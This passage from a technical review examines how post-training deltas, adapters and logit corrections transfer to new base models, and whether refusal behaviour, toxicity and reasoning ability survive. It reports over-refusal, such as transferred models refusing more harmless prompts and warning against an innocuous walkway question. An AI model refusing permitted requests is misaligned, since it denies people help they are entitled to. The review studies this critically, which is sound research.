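| | Ordinary, moved to new base | 39.5 | 25.3 | 59.8 | 62.7 |
| | Trans-PEFT, moved to new base | 77.6 | 38.9 | 64.0 | 63.5 |
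| | Retrained on new base | 79.6 | 39.1 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The ordinary adapters lost about half their GSM8K score when moved to the new base but did fine on code. Trans-PEFT came within about 2 points of retraining on every test and beat it on three of the eight. On eight commonsense tests with Qwen, the ordinary LoRA adapter averaged 69.1 after the move, compared with 84.3 for Trans-PEFT and 85.1 for retraining.

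The comparison doesn't include the new base without an adapter. Both updates had improved the bases at mathematics and code, so a Trans-PEFT adapter could score well partly by doing little harm. The scores show that the adapter avoids the damage, but they don't show how much skill it carries over.

The Qwen results also suggest that model size is not the whole explanation for the failed transfers at 1.5B. Jindal and colleagues blamed size when deltas between Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 did almost nothing, but a plain transfer of a mathematics LoRA adapter between the same two releases also failed at 7B. However, such an adapter is a much narrower change than an assistant's full delta.

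Trans-PEFT has to be part of the original training, so it can't help someone reuse a published assistant whose delta was trained without it. It also doesn't solve transfer to a base trained from a new random initialization. Gu and colleagues say that transfer from Llama 2 to Llama 3 remains infeasible.

### Moving the change in scores

A different approach leaves the new base's weights alone and changes its scores for the next token. Take a small base model B and its post-trained version P, and let z stand for the list of scores that each model gives to the possible next tokens. The new scores are

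z_M = z_T + α(z_P − z_B)

where α sets the strength of the change. Suppose the prompt is a question about the capital of France, and the target base gives 2 to "What", which would start another question, and 1 to "Paris". If post-training lowered the small model's score for "What" by 1 and raised its score for "Paris" by 2, the totals become 1 and 3, and the target now answers.

The three models need the same list of tokens, but their weights don't have to match in shape or training history. A small pair can therefore steer a much larger target, which weight addition can't do. However, all three models must run for every token, whereas weight addition leaves only one model to run. With a 7B target and a 1.5B pair, this takes roughly 40% more computation per token, plus the memory to hold the extra models.

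Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, cut the number of models from three to two. They trained a "value network", itself a pretrained language model, to predict the whole correction, so the formula becomes z_M = z_T + z_Δ. The training base stays frozen, and the value network learns what to add to the base's scores to reproduce about 86,000 ChatGPT conversations. Because the value network takes only the text as input, it can run in parallel with the target and adds little delay if the hardware has spare capacity.

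The table compares a value network trained with Llama 2 7B to full fine-tuning of each target on the same conversations. The MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Target base | MT-Bench, fine-tuned | MT-Bench, value network | IFEval, fine-tuned | IFEval, value network | GSM8K, fine-tuned | GSM8K, value network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 6.23 | 6.34 | 36.3 | 26.3 | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.08 | 6.56 | 46.6 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 27.9 |
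| CodeLlama 7B | 5.47 | 5.64 | 33.4 | 31.2 | 15.4 | 12.0 |

The 13B model matches full fine-tuning on MT-Bench but scores 10 points lower on IFEval, so the results only partly support Lu and colleagues' claim that it matches full fine-tuning at following instructions. A 1.1B value network needs less compute but is much weaker, scoring only 4.92 on MT-Bench with the 70B base.

A value network also can't transfer behavior it didn't learn in its own training. On ToxiGen, where lower scores mean less toxic output, full fine-tuning brought the 13B model down to 5.0 and the 70B model to 0, but left the 7B model at 49.8. With the 7B value network, the 13B and 70B models scored 56.8 and 43.6, much closer to the fine-tuned 7B model's score than to their own fine-tuned scores.

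*Logit Grafting* (2026) uses the three-model formula and reports better results on mathematics. Adding the score changes from a 1.5B pair to a 7B base kept 84% to 92% of the gain from fully post-training the 7B model. This changed only 4% to 13% of the generated tokens, mostly where the choice of next token was uncertain. The corrected 7B model also outperformed its 1.5B donor in several settings. Where it doesn't, a user would do better to run the donor alone, which takes far less compute.

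When the tokenizers differ, the scores must first be translated from one vocabulary to the other. Lu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B and their 1.1B value networks, which use Llama 2's vocabulary, matching tokens by character edit distance. Only one version of the network produced acceptable text, and it did worse than a network that shared Llama 3's vocabulary. One reason is that a single token can turn into several, so the model has to continue from an unfamiliar sequence. *Logit Grafting* had more success with a 1.5B Qwen pair, which raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 15%.

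*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) takes the 50 most likely next tokens from a small, safe chat model, converts them to text, re-encodes them with the target model's tokenizer and averages the two models' probabilities. When the models come from different families, about 12% of these tokens become more than one token in the target's tokenizer, and the default method drops them. The averaging usually covers only the first six tokens of a reply, which largely determine whether a model refuses, and the target generates the rest alone.

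With Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct as the safe model, five 7B and 8B models refused an average of 92% of harmful AdvBench requests, up from 38%. Four of the five had a different tokenizer from Qwen 2.5. Generation took about twice as long with one candidate reply, or five times as long with three and a judge to choose the safest. Some of the small model's tendency to refuse harmless requests also transferred. Llama 3.1 8B refused 22% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, up from 11%.

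## Whether refusal and harmlessness survive

Post-training usually teaches a chat model to turn down some requests, and the delta contains that training along with everything else. Studies of whether it still works on a new base use "safety" for at least four different things:

- the model doesn't add toxic text when it continues an offensive passage
- it refuses harmful requests
- it answers harmless requests, including those that only sound dangerous
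- it goes on refusing when a user words a harmful request to get round its training.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a model that refused every request would score perfectly on the second and fail the third completely.

Huang and colleagues measured, in Chinese, whether the model writes toxic text and whether it responds safely to harmful requests. Thakkar and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024), measured responses to harmful requests in models for medicine and finance. Yamaguchi and colleagues mostly tested whether a model assigns a higher probability to harmless sentences than to harmful ones, which is closest to the toxicity test. None of the three tested whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The scores for transfers between Llama releases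 cover instruction following, knowledge, mathematics, code and tool use, so they don't show whether the Llama 3.1 base refuses harmful requests after Llama 3's delta is added.

### Toxic continuations in Chinese

For the first test, Huang and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of passages from English web text. GPT-4 translated the passages into Traditional Chinese, and the researchers cut each one at the second comma so that the model had to continue it. They used about 1,200 of the passages most likely to provoke toxic text and about 1,000 milder ones. Perspective API, a tool that estimates how offensive a comment would seem to readers, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. Continuations that scored 0.5 or more counted as toxic.

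| Traditional Chinese 13B model | Average toxicity score | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining only | 0.16 | 8% |
| Continual pretraining, then fine-tuning | 0.09 | 4% |
| Continual pretraining + chat vector | 0.07 | 1% |
| Llama 2 Chat, then continual pretraining | 0.11 | 4% |
| Llama 2 Chat, then continual pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.08 | 3% |

(The paper prints the last column as 0.08, 0.04 and so on under a percentage sign. With about 2,200 prompts, a single toxic continuation would already be 0.05%, so a value of 0.01% is impossible and the figures must be fractions.)

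Adding the chat vector cut the share of toxic continuations from 8% to 1%, a larger reduction than fine-tuning achieved. Training Llama 2 Chat directly on Chinese text left a higher share of toxic continuations than adding the vector to the adapted base model did. But continuing text is a task that suits a base model better than an assistant. Given half a sentence, an assistant may comment on it or ask what the user wants, which keeps the toxicity score low without showing how the model would handle a harmful request.

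### Harmful requests in Chinese

The second test used a Chinese safety benchmark. Huang and colleagues drew 200 prompts from each of its seven categories and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each reply was safe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies, and the last column averages the seven categories.

| Model | Insults | Discrimination | Crime | Privacy | Physical harm | Mental health | Ethics | Average |
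|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional Chinese 13B** | | | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 66.0 | 24.0 | 37.5 | 15.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 21.4 |
| Chat vector | 13.5 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuned + chat vector | 7.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained on Chinese and fine-tuned | 13.0 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
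| **Chinese-LLaMA 13B** | | | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| Chat vector | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuned + chat vector | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Half the chat vector | 47.5 | 28.5 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned + half the chat vector | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

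On the Traditional Chinese model, the improvement on insults and crime is far too large to be chance. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's examples had evidently taught the model to answer questions but not when to refuse them. The vector added much of the missing refusal behavior, and combining it with fine-tuning gave the lowest average.

The vector alone did slightly worse than fine-tuning on physical harm, with 11 unsafe replies out of 200 compared with 3, but this small difference may be due to chance. Chinese-LLaMA's fine-tuned version was already fairly safe, so the vector had less room to improve it. Adding the vector reduced unsafe replies across all seven categories from 24 to 8 out of 1,400.

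GPT-3.5 checked the replies for unsafe content, so a reply could be rated safe without refusing the request, for example if it missed the point or changed the subject.

### Refusals in English

Many of the safe replies from models with only the chat vector added were in English. These replies show that the model can recognise a harmful request in Chinese, but not that it can refuse one in Chinese.

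The share of replies in Chinese roughly limits how misleading the Traditional Chinese result could be. The vector-only model gave 86 unsafe replies to 1,400 prompts and answered about 876 of those prompts in Chinese. Even if all 86 unsafe replies were in Chinese, about 10% of its Chinese replies would be unsafe, compared with 21% for the fine-tuned model. However, the model may have switched to English on the prompts that most needed a refusal, and it's unclear what it would have written in Chinese.

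The fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model with the vector is better evidence. It replied to every safety prompt in Chinese, so its safety can't come from English refusals. Only 3.4% of its replies were unsafe, compared with 21.4% after fine-tuning alone. So the vector can make a model behave more safely in the target language, at least when the model has also learned to reply in that language.

### Safety at less than full strength

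Without fine-tuning, Chinese-LLaMA did not reliably reply in Chinese when given the full chat vector. Halving the vector fixed this but brought back unsafe replies. The fine-tuned model with half the vector replied safely and in Chinese, although fine-tuning alone had already made it fairly safe.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) shows that a reduced delta also loses safety on the base it came from. It mixed the instruct versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with their own bases, which is equivalent to adding each delta to its original base with a coefficient below 1. As the base's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text about minority groups, fell from the instruct models' level towards that of the bases, which were about 43% to 60% safe. The loss in Chinese-LLaMA therefore need not be a failure of transfer.

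Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed across the mixtures, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The base model already has the knowledge, and post-training mainly affects what the model does with it. A transferred model therefore depends on its refusals to keep that knowledge out of its replies.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that any mixture of a base and its instruct model must be at least as safe as the base, which anyone can already download. The mixture may know nothing dangerous that the base doesn't, but it could still behave less safely. A base model often fails to give a useful answer to a harmful request because it doesn't follow requests. Adding part of a delta could be enough to make it answer requests but not enough to make it refuse harmful ones. Huang and colleagues give no unsafe rate for the adapted base alone,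 so their half-strength result can't show whether this happens.

### Medicine and finance models

Thakkar and colleagues added the Llama 3 Instruct delta at full strength to two Llama 3 8B models that another group had trained further on medicine or finance. This is the chat-vector sum with a specialised model as the target. They tested the models on 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and separately on 659 "red-team" prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies. Two safety classifiers labelled the replies, and the table gives the percentage labelled safe.

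| Llama 3 8B model | Medicine, red-team | Medicine, BeaverTails | Finance, red-team | Finance, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model | 29.7 | 67.8 | 53.0 | 79.7 |
| With DPO | 39.6 | 68.5 | 35.1 | 68.5 |
| With ORPO, another preference-training method | 45.8 | 81.5 | 49.6 | 83.7 |
| Interpolated with Llama 3 Instruct | 92.3 | 95.5 | 92.4 | 96.3 |
| With Llama 3 delta | 98.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
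| Llama 3 Instruct | 98.8 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

Both models became about as safe as Llama 3 Instruct. If we treat Instruct as what redoing the post-training would produce, the delta kept between 98% and 102% of the safety gain. The red-team result is more convincing than the BeaverTails result, because the Llama 3 base model is already safe on 71% of the BeaverTails prompts but only 23% of the red-team prompts.

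The specialised models also kept most of their knowledge. Average scores went from 61.4 to 61.3 in medicine and from 74.5 to 74.1 in finance. Individual finance scores changed more, though. Accuracy on ConvFinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, fell from 74.4 to 67.6, while the score on a test of financial sentiment rose by almost 9 points.

The preference-training runs are a poor comparison for the delta. Thakkar and colleagues trained small adapters on only 7,000 examples, and DPO made the finance model less safe. When they instead trained all the weights of the medicine model with ORPO, the share of safe responses on BeaverTails rose to 89.6%, and a better dataset also helped the adapter version. The delta still did better in each case. All these runs were far smaller than the post-training behind Llama 3 Instruct, so they show what a small team could do with little data.

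Interpolation was less safe than addition. In one medicine test, interpolation produced 89% safe replies when Instruct had 70% of the weight and 79% when it had 30%. Thakkar and colleagues attribute the lower safety to interference from changing all the parameters. A simpler explanation, and probably the right one, is that interpolation applies only part of Instruct's post-training. When Thakkar and colleagues varied the coefficients used in addition, setting both to 1 worked best, and smaller values hurt performance.

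### Code and mathematics

The same method had mixed results with Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding the Instruct delta made the code model safer with little effect on its coding, but it made the mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that mathematics depends on reasoning abilities that are especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

That could explain the loss in mathematics, but not why a delta meant to make the model safer made it less safe. Training on mathematics may have moved the model so far from the Qwen 2.5 base that the delta no longer had its original effect. Randomly dropping half the entries in each weight change before adding them improved both measures somewhat, which suggests that the changes interfered with each other, though mathematical ability still didn't recover.

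The donor limits what a successful transfer can achieve. Llama 3 Instruct was almost perfectly safe on both tests, and Thakkar and colleagues warn that a weaker donor might give different results. The value networks of Lu and colleagues had the same limit: they left larger models about as toxic as the small model the networks were trained with.

### The safety tests for ElChat

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the chat vector with ElChat, their method for adapting a chat model directly, on translated versions of three tests. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite answers based on common false beliefs. On ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, which covers less explicit hate speech, the score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns a higher probability to a harmless sentence than to a harmful one. The table shows each method's average scores across seven languages.

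| Model | TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 | TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 | ToxiGen, Qwen 2.5 | ToxiGen, Llama 3.1 | ImplicitHate, Qwen 2.5 | ImplicitHate, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 36 | 36 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Chat model trained on new language, no repair | 56 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| ElChat | 56 | 37 | 16 | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Chat vector | 56 | 25 | 22 | 19 | 20 | 16 |

The chat vector beat ElChat on ToxiGen and ImplicitHate with both Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and again with Qwen3 14B in the three languages tested. On TruthfulQA, it matched ElChat with Qwen 2.5 but scored 11 points below the original chat model with Llama 3.1. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ElChat is more robust for safety.

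The tests are too indirect to support that conclusion. By these scores, the original assistants from Meta and Alibaba are the least safe models on ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, although they have had the most safety training. Training them on web documents in the new languages roughly doubled their scores. Those documents did not teach refusal, so the rise more likely reflects improved ability in the language. The base model that received the chat vector had also been trained on those documents, and without a score for that base, readers can't tell how much the vector added.

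Neither test requires the model to reply to anyone. An assistant could give a hateful sentence a high probability as text and still refuse to write one on request, or give it a low probability and still comply.

TruthfulQA has a different weakness. When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 Instruct on raw text without expanding its vocabulary, the model scored 94% in Sinhala and 0% in Tamil and Amharic. A model's truthfulness is unlikely to vary that much between languages, so the answer format probably accounts for much of the score. For example, the model may habitually choose options in one position. Even a reliable truthfulness score would be weak evidence of how the model responds to a request for help with a crime.

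*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that, in ordinary fine-tuning, merging a model's weights from before and after training limits the loss of safety. ElChat does a similar merge with the original chat model, but this lowered its ToxiGen scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that the original model scores worst on these tests, so merging it back in lowers the score. The same merge might well have helped on a test of refusal.

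### Why English refusals can work in other languages

The Chinese results need some explanation, because Llama 2 Chat learned to refuse mostly from English conversations. They may arise partly because a model uses much the same internal mechanisms to refuse in every language.

A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers called activations. One pattern in these activations, called the refusal direction, strongly influences whether the model refuses. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) identified this direction separately from German, Chinese and Thai prompts in three models. Each version also controlled refusal in the other languages for which the models had effective safety training. If a chat vector strengthens a mechanism that all these languages share, it doesn't need to contain separate refusals for Chinese.

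This would also help explain why a model with the vector responds to a Chinese request with a refusal in English. The shared mechanism affects whether the model refuses, while other parts of the delta affect which language it uses.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that refusal directions found with English and Belarusian prompts worked in all the languages tested, but those found with Bashkir and Tajik prompts had no measurable effect, even in Bashkir and Tajik. This is partly good news for chat vectors, which are usually transferred from English to the new language, because the English direction did carry over.

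But a shared refusal mechanism helps only if harmful requests trigger it. In Yoruba, which Wang and colleagues class as poorly covered by safety training, the unmodified Gemma 2 9B complied with about 58% of harmful requests, even though the refusal direction influenced its behaviour in that language too. The model may not recognise many of these requests as harmful. Continual pretraining in Yoruba could improve that recognition, and the chat vector could then make the model refuse. Neither study tested this combination, because both used finished assistants and did not add a chat vector to a new base.

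A direct test would train the base model on a language in which the donor rarely refuses, add the chat vector, and compare the resulting model's refusals with the donor's. It would also need to record the language of each reply to avoid the ambiguity in the Chinese results.

### Refusing harmless requests

A high refusal rate can also mean that the model refuses too much. In one example from Thakkar and colleagues, the medicine or finance model answered "how do I make a walkway slippery?" with a list of methods, while the version with the delta warned that slippery walkways cause falls. The warning is sensible, but someone might ask for a film scene or a safety test. Thakkar and colleagues count the change as an improvement, but their experiment has no matching set of harmless requests to show whether the model also refuses more of those.

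The ordinary benchmarks provide some evidence against over-refusal, since a model that refused everything could not have done well on the Vicuna questions in Chinese or kept its scores in medicine. But over-refusal shows up mainly on harmless requests that share words with harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and these benchmarks rarely include them.

Changing the coefficient may not help much, because it scales the whole delta, strengthening or weakening useful and mistaken refusals together. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between safety and over-refusal, and argues for finer control over which parameters change.

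Transfer through scores has the same problem, as ALIGNBEAM showed when mistaken refusals rose. Chat-vector studies could likewise report refusals of both harmful and harmless requests with little extra work.

*AlignMerge* (2025) describes both excessive and insufficient refusal. Its safety-trained source model sometimes refused to discuss protests or security training at all. Plain merging with other models avoided some refusals, but the merged models occasionally gave borderline answers to harmful or dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). Many of these answers scored below the toxicity classifier's threshold, so counting toxic replies would have missed them. *AlignMerge* detected them partly with its own measure of distance from the safety model, which is weaker evidence than independent human ratings would be.

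### Adversarial prompts

There is less evidence on whether a transferred model resists attempts to get round its refusals. The Chinese safety benchmark also defines six kinds of instruction attack, but Huang and colleagues used only its seven publicly available categories of ordinary prompts. The red-team prompts in the medicine and finance study are harder, since people wrote them to provoke a bad reply. But they are a fixed list, while a real attacker can change a request after the model refuses it.

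A good score on such a list is therefore weak evidence about a new combination of weights. The donor's developers may have tested their assistant thoroughly, but they didn't test it with the target base's changes added. Continual pretraining may have introduced phrasings of requests that the donor could barely process, particularly in a new language, and the donor's safety record can't show how the transferred model will respond to them.

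## Transferring reasoning training

A reasoning model writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers, and special markers separate the working from the answer. Developers train models to do this in two ways. The first is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The second is distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's worked solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 Distill models by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on the output of its reasoning model R1.

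A reasoning delta may cause more trouble than a chat delta, partly because reasoning outputs are longer. Suppose a transferred model has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of going wrong and never recovering. It would fail in about 2% of 200-token chat replies and 63% of 10,000-token reasoning traces. Reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes, so the real difference should be smaller. The model also has to produce the marker that ends its reasoning, or the user never gets a separate answer.

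Reinforcement learning may also add less than it appears to. In *Predictable GRPO* (2026), three small models trained on GSM8K improved on most of eight other mathematics benchmarks. But on two recent sets of competition problems, the two models without earlier reasoning training stayed at or near zero. The third, an R1 Distill model, went from 1.3% to 6.2% on one of them. This suggests that the training mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. If so, transferring the delta from that training would do little for a target model that lacks them.

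### Which model to subtract

A reasoning model R often has two ancestors, a base model B and an assistant A made from B. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in B, 0.56 in A and 0.58 in R. The table shows the result of adding each possible delta to the same weight in a target base (0.47) and in an assistant made from that target (0.53).

| Delta | Size | Added to target base | Added to target assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
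| R − B | +0.08 | 0.55 (assistant and reasoning training) | 0.61 (assistant training twice) |
| R − A | +0.02 | 0.49 (reasoning training alone) | 0.55 (assistant and reasoning training) |

So R − B should be added to a base and R − A to an assistant. Adding R − B to an assistant applies the ordinary post-training at about double strength, which is risky because task arithmetic in the Iberian languages broke down at a coefficient of about 1.5.

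A model's name doesn't always show which model it was trained from. Cao and colleagues point out in a footnote that DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from the Llama 3.1 base, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B from Llama 3.3 Instruct. Subtracting the Llama 3.1 base runs without an error at both sizes, but it isolates DeepSeek's training only at 8B. At 70B, the delta also includes all of Meta's post-training.

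Averaging two models mixes these changes too. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) works this out for models that also take images. If V is the model that is to learn to reason and A is the checkpoint where the other model's reinforcement learning began, moving V part of the way towards R gives

V + λ(R − V) = V + λ(A − V) + λ(R − A)

Only the last term comes from reinforcement learning. The middle term pulls V towards A, which may undo some of what made V useful.

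A further possibility is to subtract a sibling. Suppose a developer trains B with reinforcement learning to get R, and separately fine-tunes B on the same problems to get S. Then

R − S = (R − B) − (S − B)

The subtraction is meant to cancel knowledge common to both runs and leave only reasoning. But adding this delta to a new model also subtracts whatever fine-tuning taught S. *Knowledge is Not Enough* criticises the method for lacking a formal basis. Its own skill vector, which comes from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, is nearly orthogonal to the fine-tuning change. If the changes from separate runs were also nearly orthogonal, they would have almost nothing in common to cancel, and subtracting S would mainly add an unwanted change.

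### A reasoning vector from GSM8K

In *Reasoning Vectors*, Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025) used public Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the weights of a model fine-tuned on the GSM8K training problems from those of a model trained on the same problems with GRPO, then added the difference to the official Instruct model at full strength. One passage describes the GRPO model as "further trained", so it may have been trained from the fine-tuned model rather than separately from the same starting model. "Prompt" in the table means the tester also asked the model to think step by step.

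| Benchmark | 1.5B Instruct | + vector | + vector and prompt | 7B Instruct | + vector | + vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (five tasks) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

The abstract reports gains of 4.9 points on GSM8K and 12.3 on BIG-Bench Hard for the smaller model. Both figures compare the model with the vector and the prompt to the original model with neither. Zbeeb and colleagues don't test the original model with the prompt, so it's unclear how much the prompt alone would have added. The vector alone added 2.6 points on GSM8K at 1.5B and 3.6 at 7B, each measured in a single run.

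The low starting scores are a bigger problem. The 7B Instruct model scores 55.3 on GSM8K here, whereas Gu and colleagues got 84.9 from a Qwen 2.5 7B model after a small fine-tune on mathematics. The official Instruct model is unlikely to be so much worse, so the scoring probably missed many correct answers. On the five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, guessing on just the multiple-choice questions would score about 11% overall, more than the original 1.5B model's 6.7%. Much of the 10-point gain from the vector may therefore come from giving answers in the expected format. At 7B, where the starting score was well above guessing, the vector added only 0.9 points.

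Zbeeb and colleagues also altered GSM8K by making the problems harder, adding irrelevant numbers and typing errors, or shuffling the sentences. The vector still added 2.6 to 3.7 points to the 1.5B model's score. These gains are unlikely to come from memorised answers, but a model that had only learned to present its answers better would also gain on the altered problems. Zbeeb and colleagues note that the replies became more structured and consistent in format, but don't report how long the replies were.

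They rely most on the reverse test, in which subtracting the vector cut GSM8K accuracy from 45.1 to 33.4. They take this as compelling evidence that the vector contains reasoning. But a weight change unrelated to reasoning can easily damage a model, so subtracting a random vector of the same size would have been a useful control.

The example Zbeeb and colleagues print doesn't support their case either. In a problem about fellowship applicants, the model with the vector calculates that 240 people failed the second stage. A few lines later, it calculates a fraction of that group but uses 360 as the group's size. They present the resulting answer, 294, as correct.

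### Reinforcement learning in Tülu and OLMo

Lin and colleagues took a delta from Tülu 3.1, whose last post-training stage was GRPO, but the delta also includes the effects of the earlier stages. Adding it to the Llama 3.0 base raised GSM8K from 55.6 to 85.8 and MATH from 17.3 to 39.5, just over 90% of Tülu's own gain on each test. The earlier stages probably account for most of this improvement.

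For OLMo 2 7B, they transferred one delta taken after preference training and another taken after reinforcement learning, the last stage. The difference between the two resulting models' GSM8K scores shows what reinforcement learning adds.

| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Base alone | With training up to preference stage | With reinforcement learning too | Added by last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final base (the developer's own models) | 67.2 | 82.5 | 85.3 | +2.8 |
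| Middle of second pretraining phase | 63.7 | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 |
| End of web phase | 24.4 | 40.4 | 40.2 | −0.2 |
| Very early | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |

The last stage helped the late checkpoint as much as it helped OLMo itself, but did nothing for the checkpoints that were poor at mathematics. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens existing abilities. However, the gain was less than 3 points, which could partly be due to chance on a test of this size. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 also solve problems in a few lines, so the result may not extend to models that write pages of reasoning.

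The same algorithm can produce different reasoning deltas. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far GRPO moved each weight matrix relative to its size. Training on GSM8K moved the weights much more than training on science questions or code, and the largest changes were in certain matrices and layers. A coefficient that suits a mathematics delta may therefore not suit a code delta.

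It would help to know in advance whether a delta will work on a target model. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) warns that adding a reasoning delta can do harm when the two models have diverged, and uses the symmetries of their weights to address this. Zhou and colleagues looked for a warning sign in their distillation experiments and found that transfer was more reliable when the base model's delta pointed in a similar direction to the delta from distilling the post-trained model itself. But measuring this similarity requires the training run that the transfer is meant to avoid, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

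### DeepSeek's reasoning in a Thai assistant

The most detailed test with long reasoning comes from SCB 10X, a company in Bangkok. In *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day*, Pipatanakul, Taveekitworachai and colleagues (2025) combined Typhoon 2 70B, their Thai assistant built on Llama 3.1 70B, with the 70B R1 Distill model. DeepSeek had trained R1 Distill on 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 general ones. It was strong at mathematics and code but often failed to reply in the user's language. When asked in Thai to convert a point to polar coordinates, it replied entirely in Chinese.

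They built the combined model in two steps:

1. Fine-tune Typhoon on 17,000 English reasoning examples, 6,500 Thai translations and 500 Thai prompts that R1 had answered. The translations have questions and solutions in Thai, but the reasoning stays in English.
2. Merge this model with R1 Distill. The reasoning model gets 75% of the weight from the first layer to layer 53. Its share then falls steadily to 12.5% at the last layer, on the theory that earlier layers handle comprehension and abstract thought while later ones produce fluent text.

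The merge subtracts the Llama 3.1 base from both models, although R1 Distill 70B came from Llama 3.3 Instruct. This matters less than it would in a chat-vector sum, because the two shares add up to 1. In the earlier layers, with T for the fine-tuned Typhoon,

B + 0.75(R − B) + 0.25(T − B) = 0.75R + 0.25T

and the base cancels out. (It still has some influence, because the merging method randomly drops entries from the deltas and scales up the rest.) As in any average, neither model's training is at full strength.

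All scores below are percentages. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. The third and fourth rows show the first trials of uniform and falling weights, which used less Thai fine-tuning data.

| 70B model | Replies in Thai | Replies with reasoning | IFEval, Thai | MATH500, English | MATH500, Thai | LiveCodeBench, Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon 2 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 81.4 | 66.2 | 60.9 | 36.4 |
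| R1 Distill | 19.0 | 84.2 | 74.3 | 88.4 | 78.7 | 62.8 |
| Merged, 75% R1 Distill in all layers | 59.8 | 100.0 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 61.0 |
| Merged, R1 Distill's share falling | 87.6 | 100.0 | 75.7 | 90.0 | 81.9 | 58.5 |
| Final model | 96.0 | 99.9 | 75.9 | 90.4 | 83.5 | 57.3 |
| Merged without fine-tuning | 90.8 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 88.2 | 67.9 | 47.3 |
| Fine-tuned without merging | 98.6 | 97.7 | 60.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 34.6 |

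Here the answers clearly improved, not just their format. The model with fine-tuning alone wrote out its reasoning in nearly every reply but scored only 72.8 on MATH500 in English. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, it got 10%, the same as Typhoon, while the final model got 63%. Fine-tuning taught Typhoon the format of a reasoning model, but most of the ability came from DeepSeek's weights.

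Merging alone was not enough either. It gave the model nearly all of R1 Distill's mathematical ability in English but much less in Thai, and a third of the merged model's replies had no reasoning. Thai instruction following fell by 23 points. The fine-tuning seems to have been necessary to connect Thai questions with English reasoning, and it cost only about $120 in computing time.

Lowering R1 Distill's share in the later layers raised the share of replies in Thai from 60% to 88%, with only small losses in mathematics and code. This result supports the theory about layers, but the change also reduced R1 Distill's share of the model overall. A uniform merge with the same overall share would show how much the position of the layers matters.

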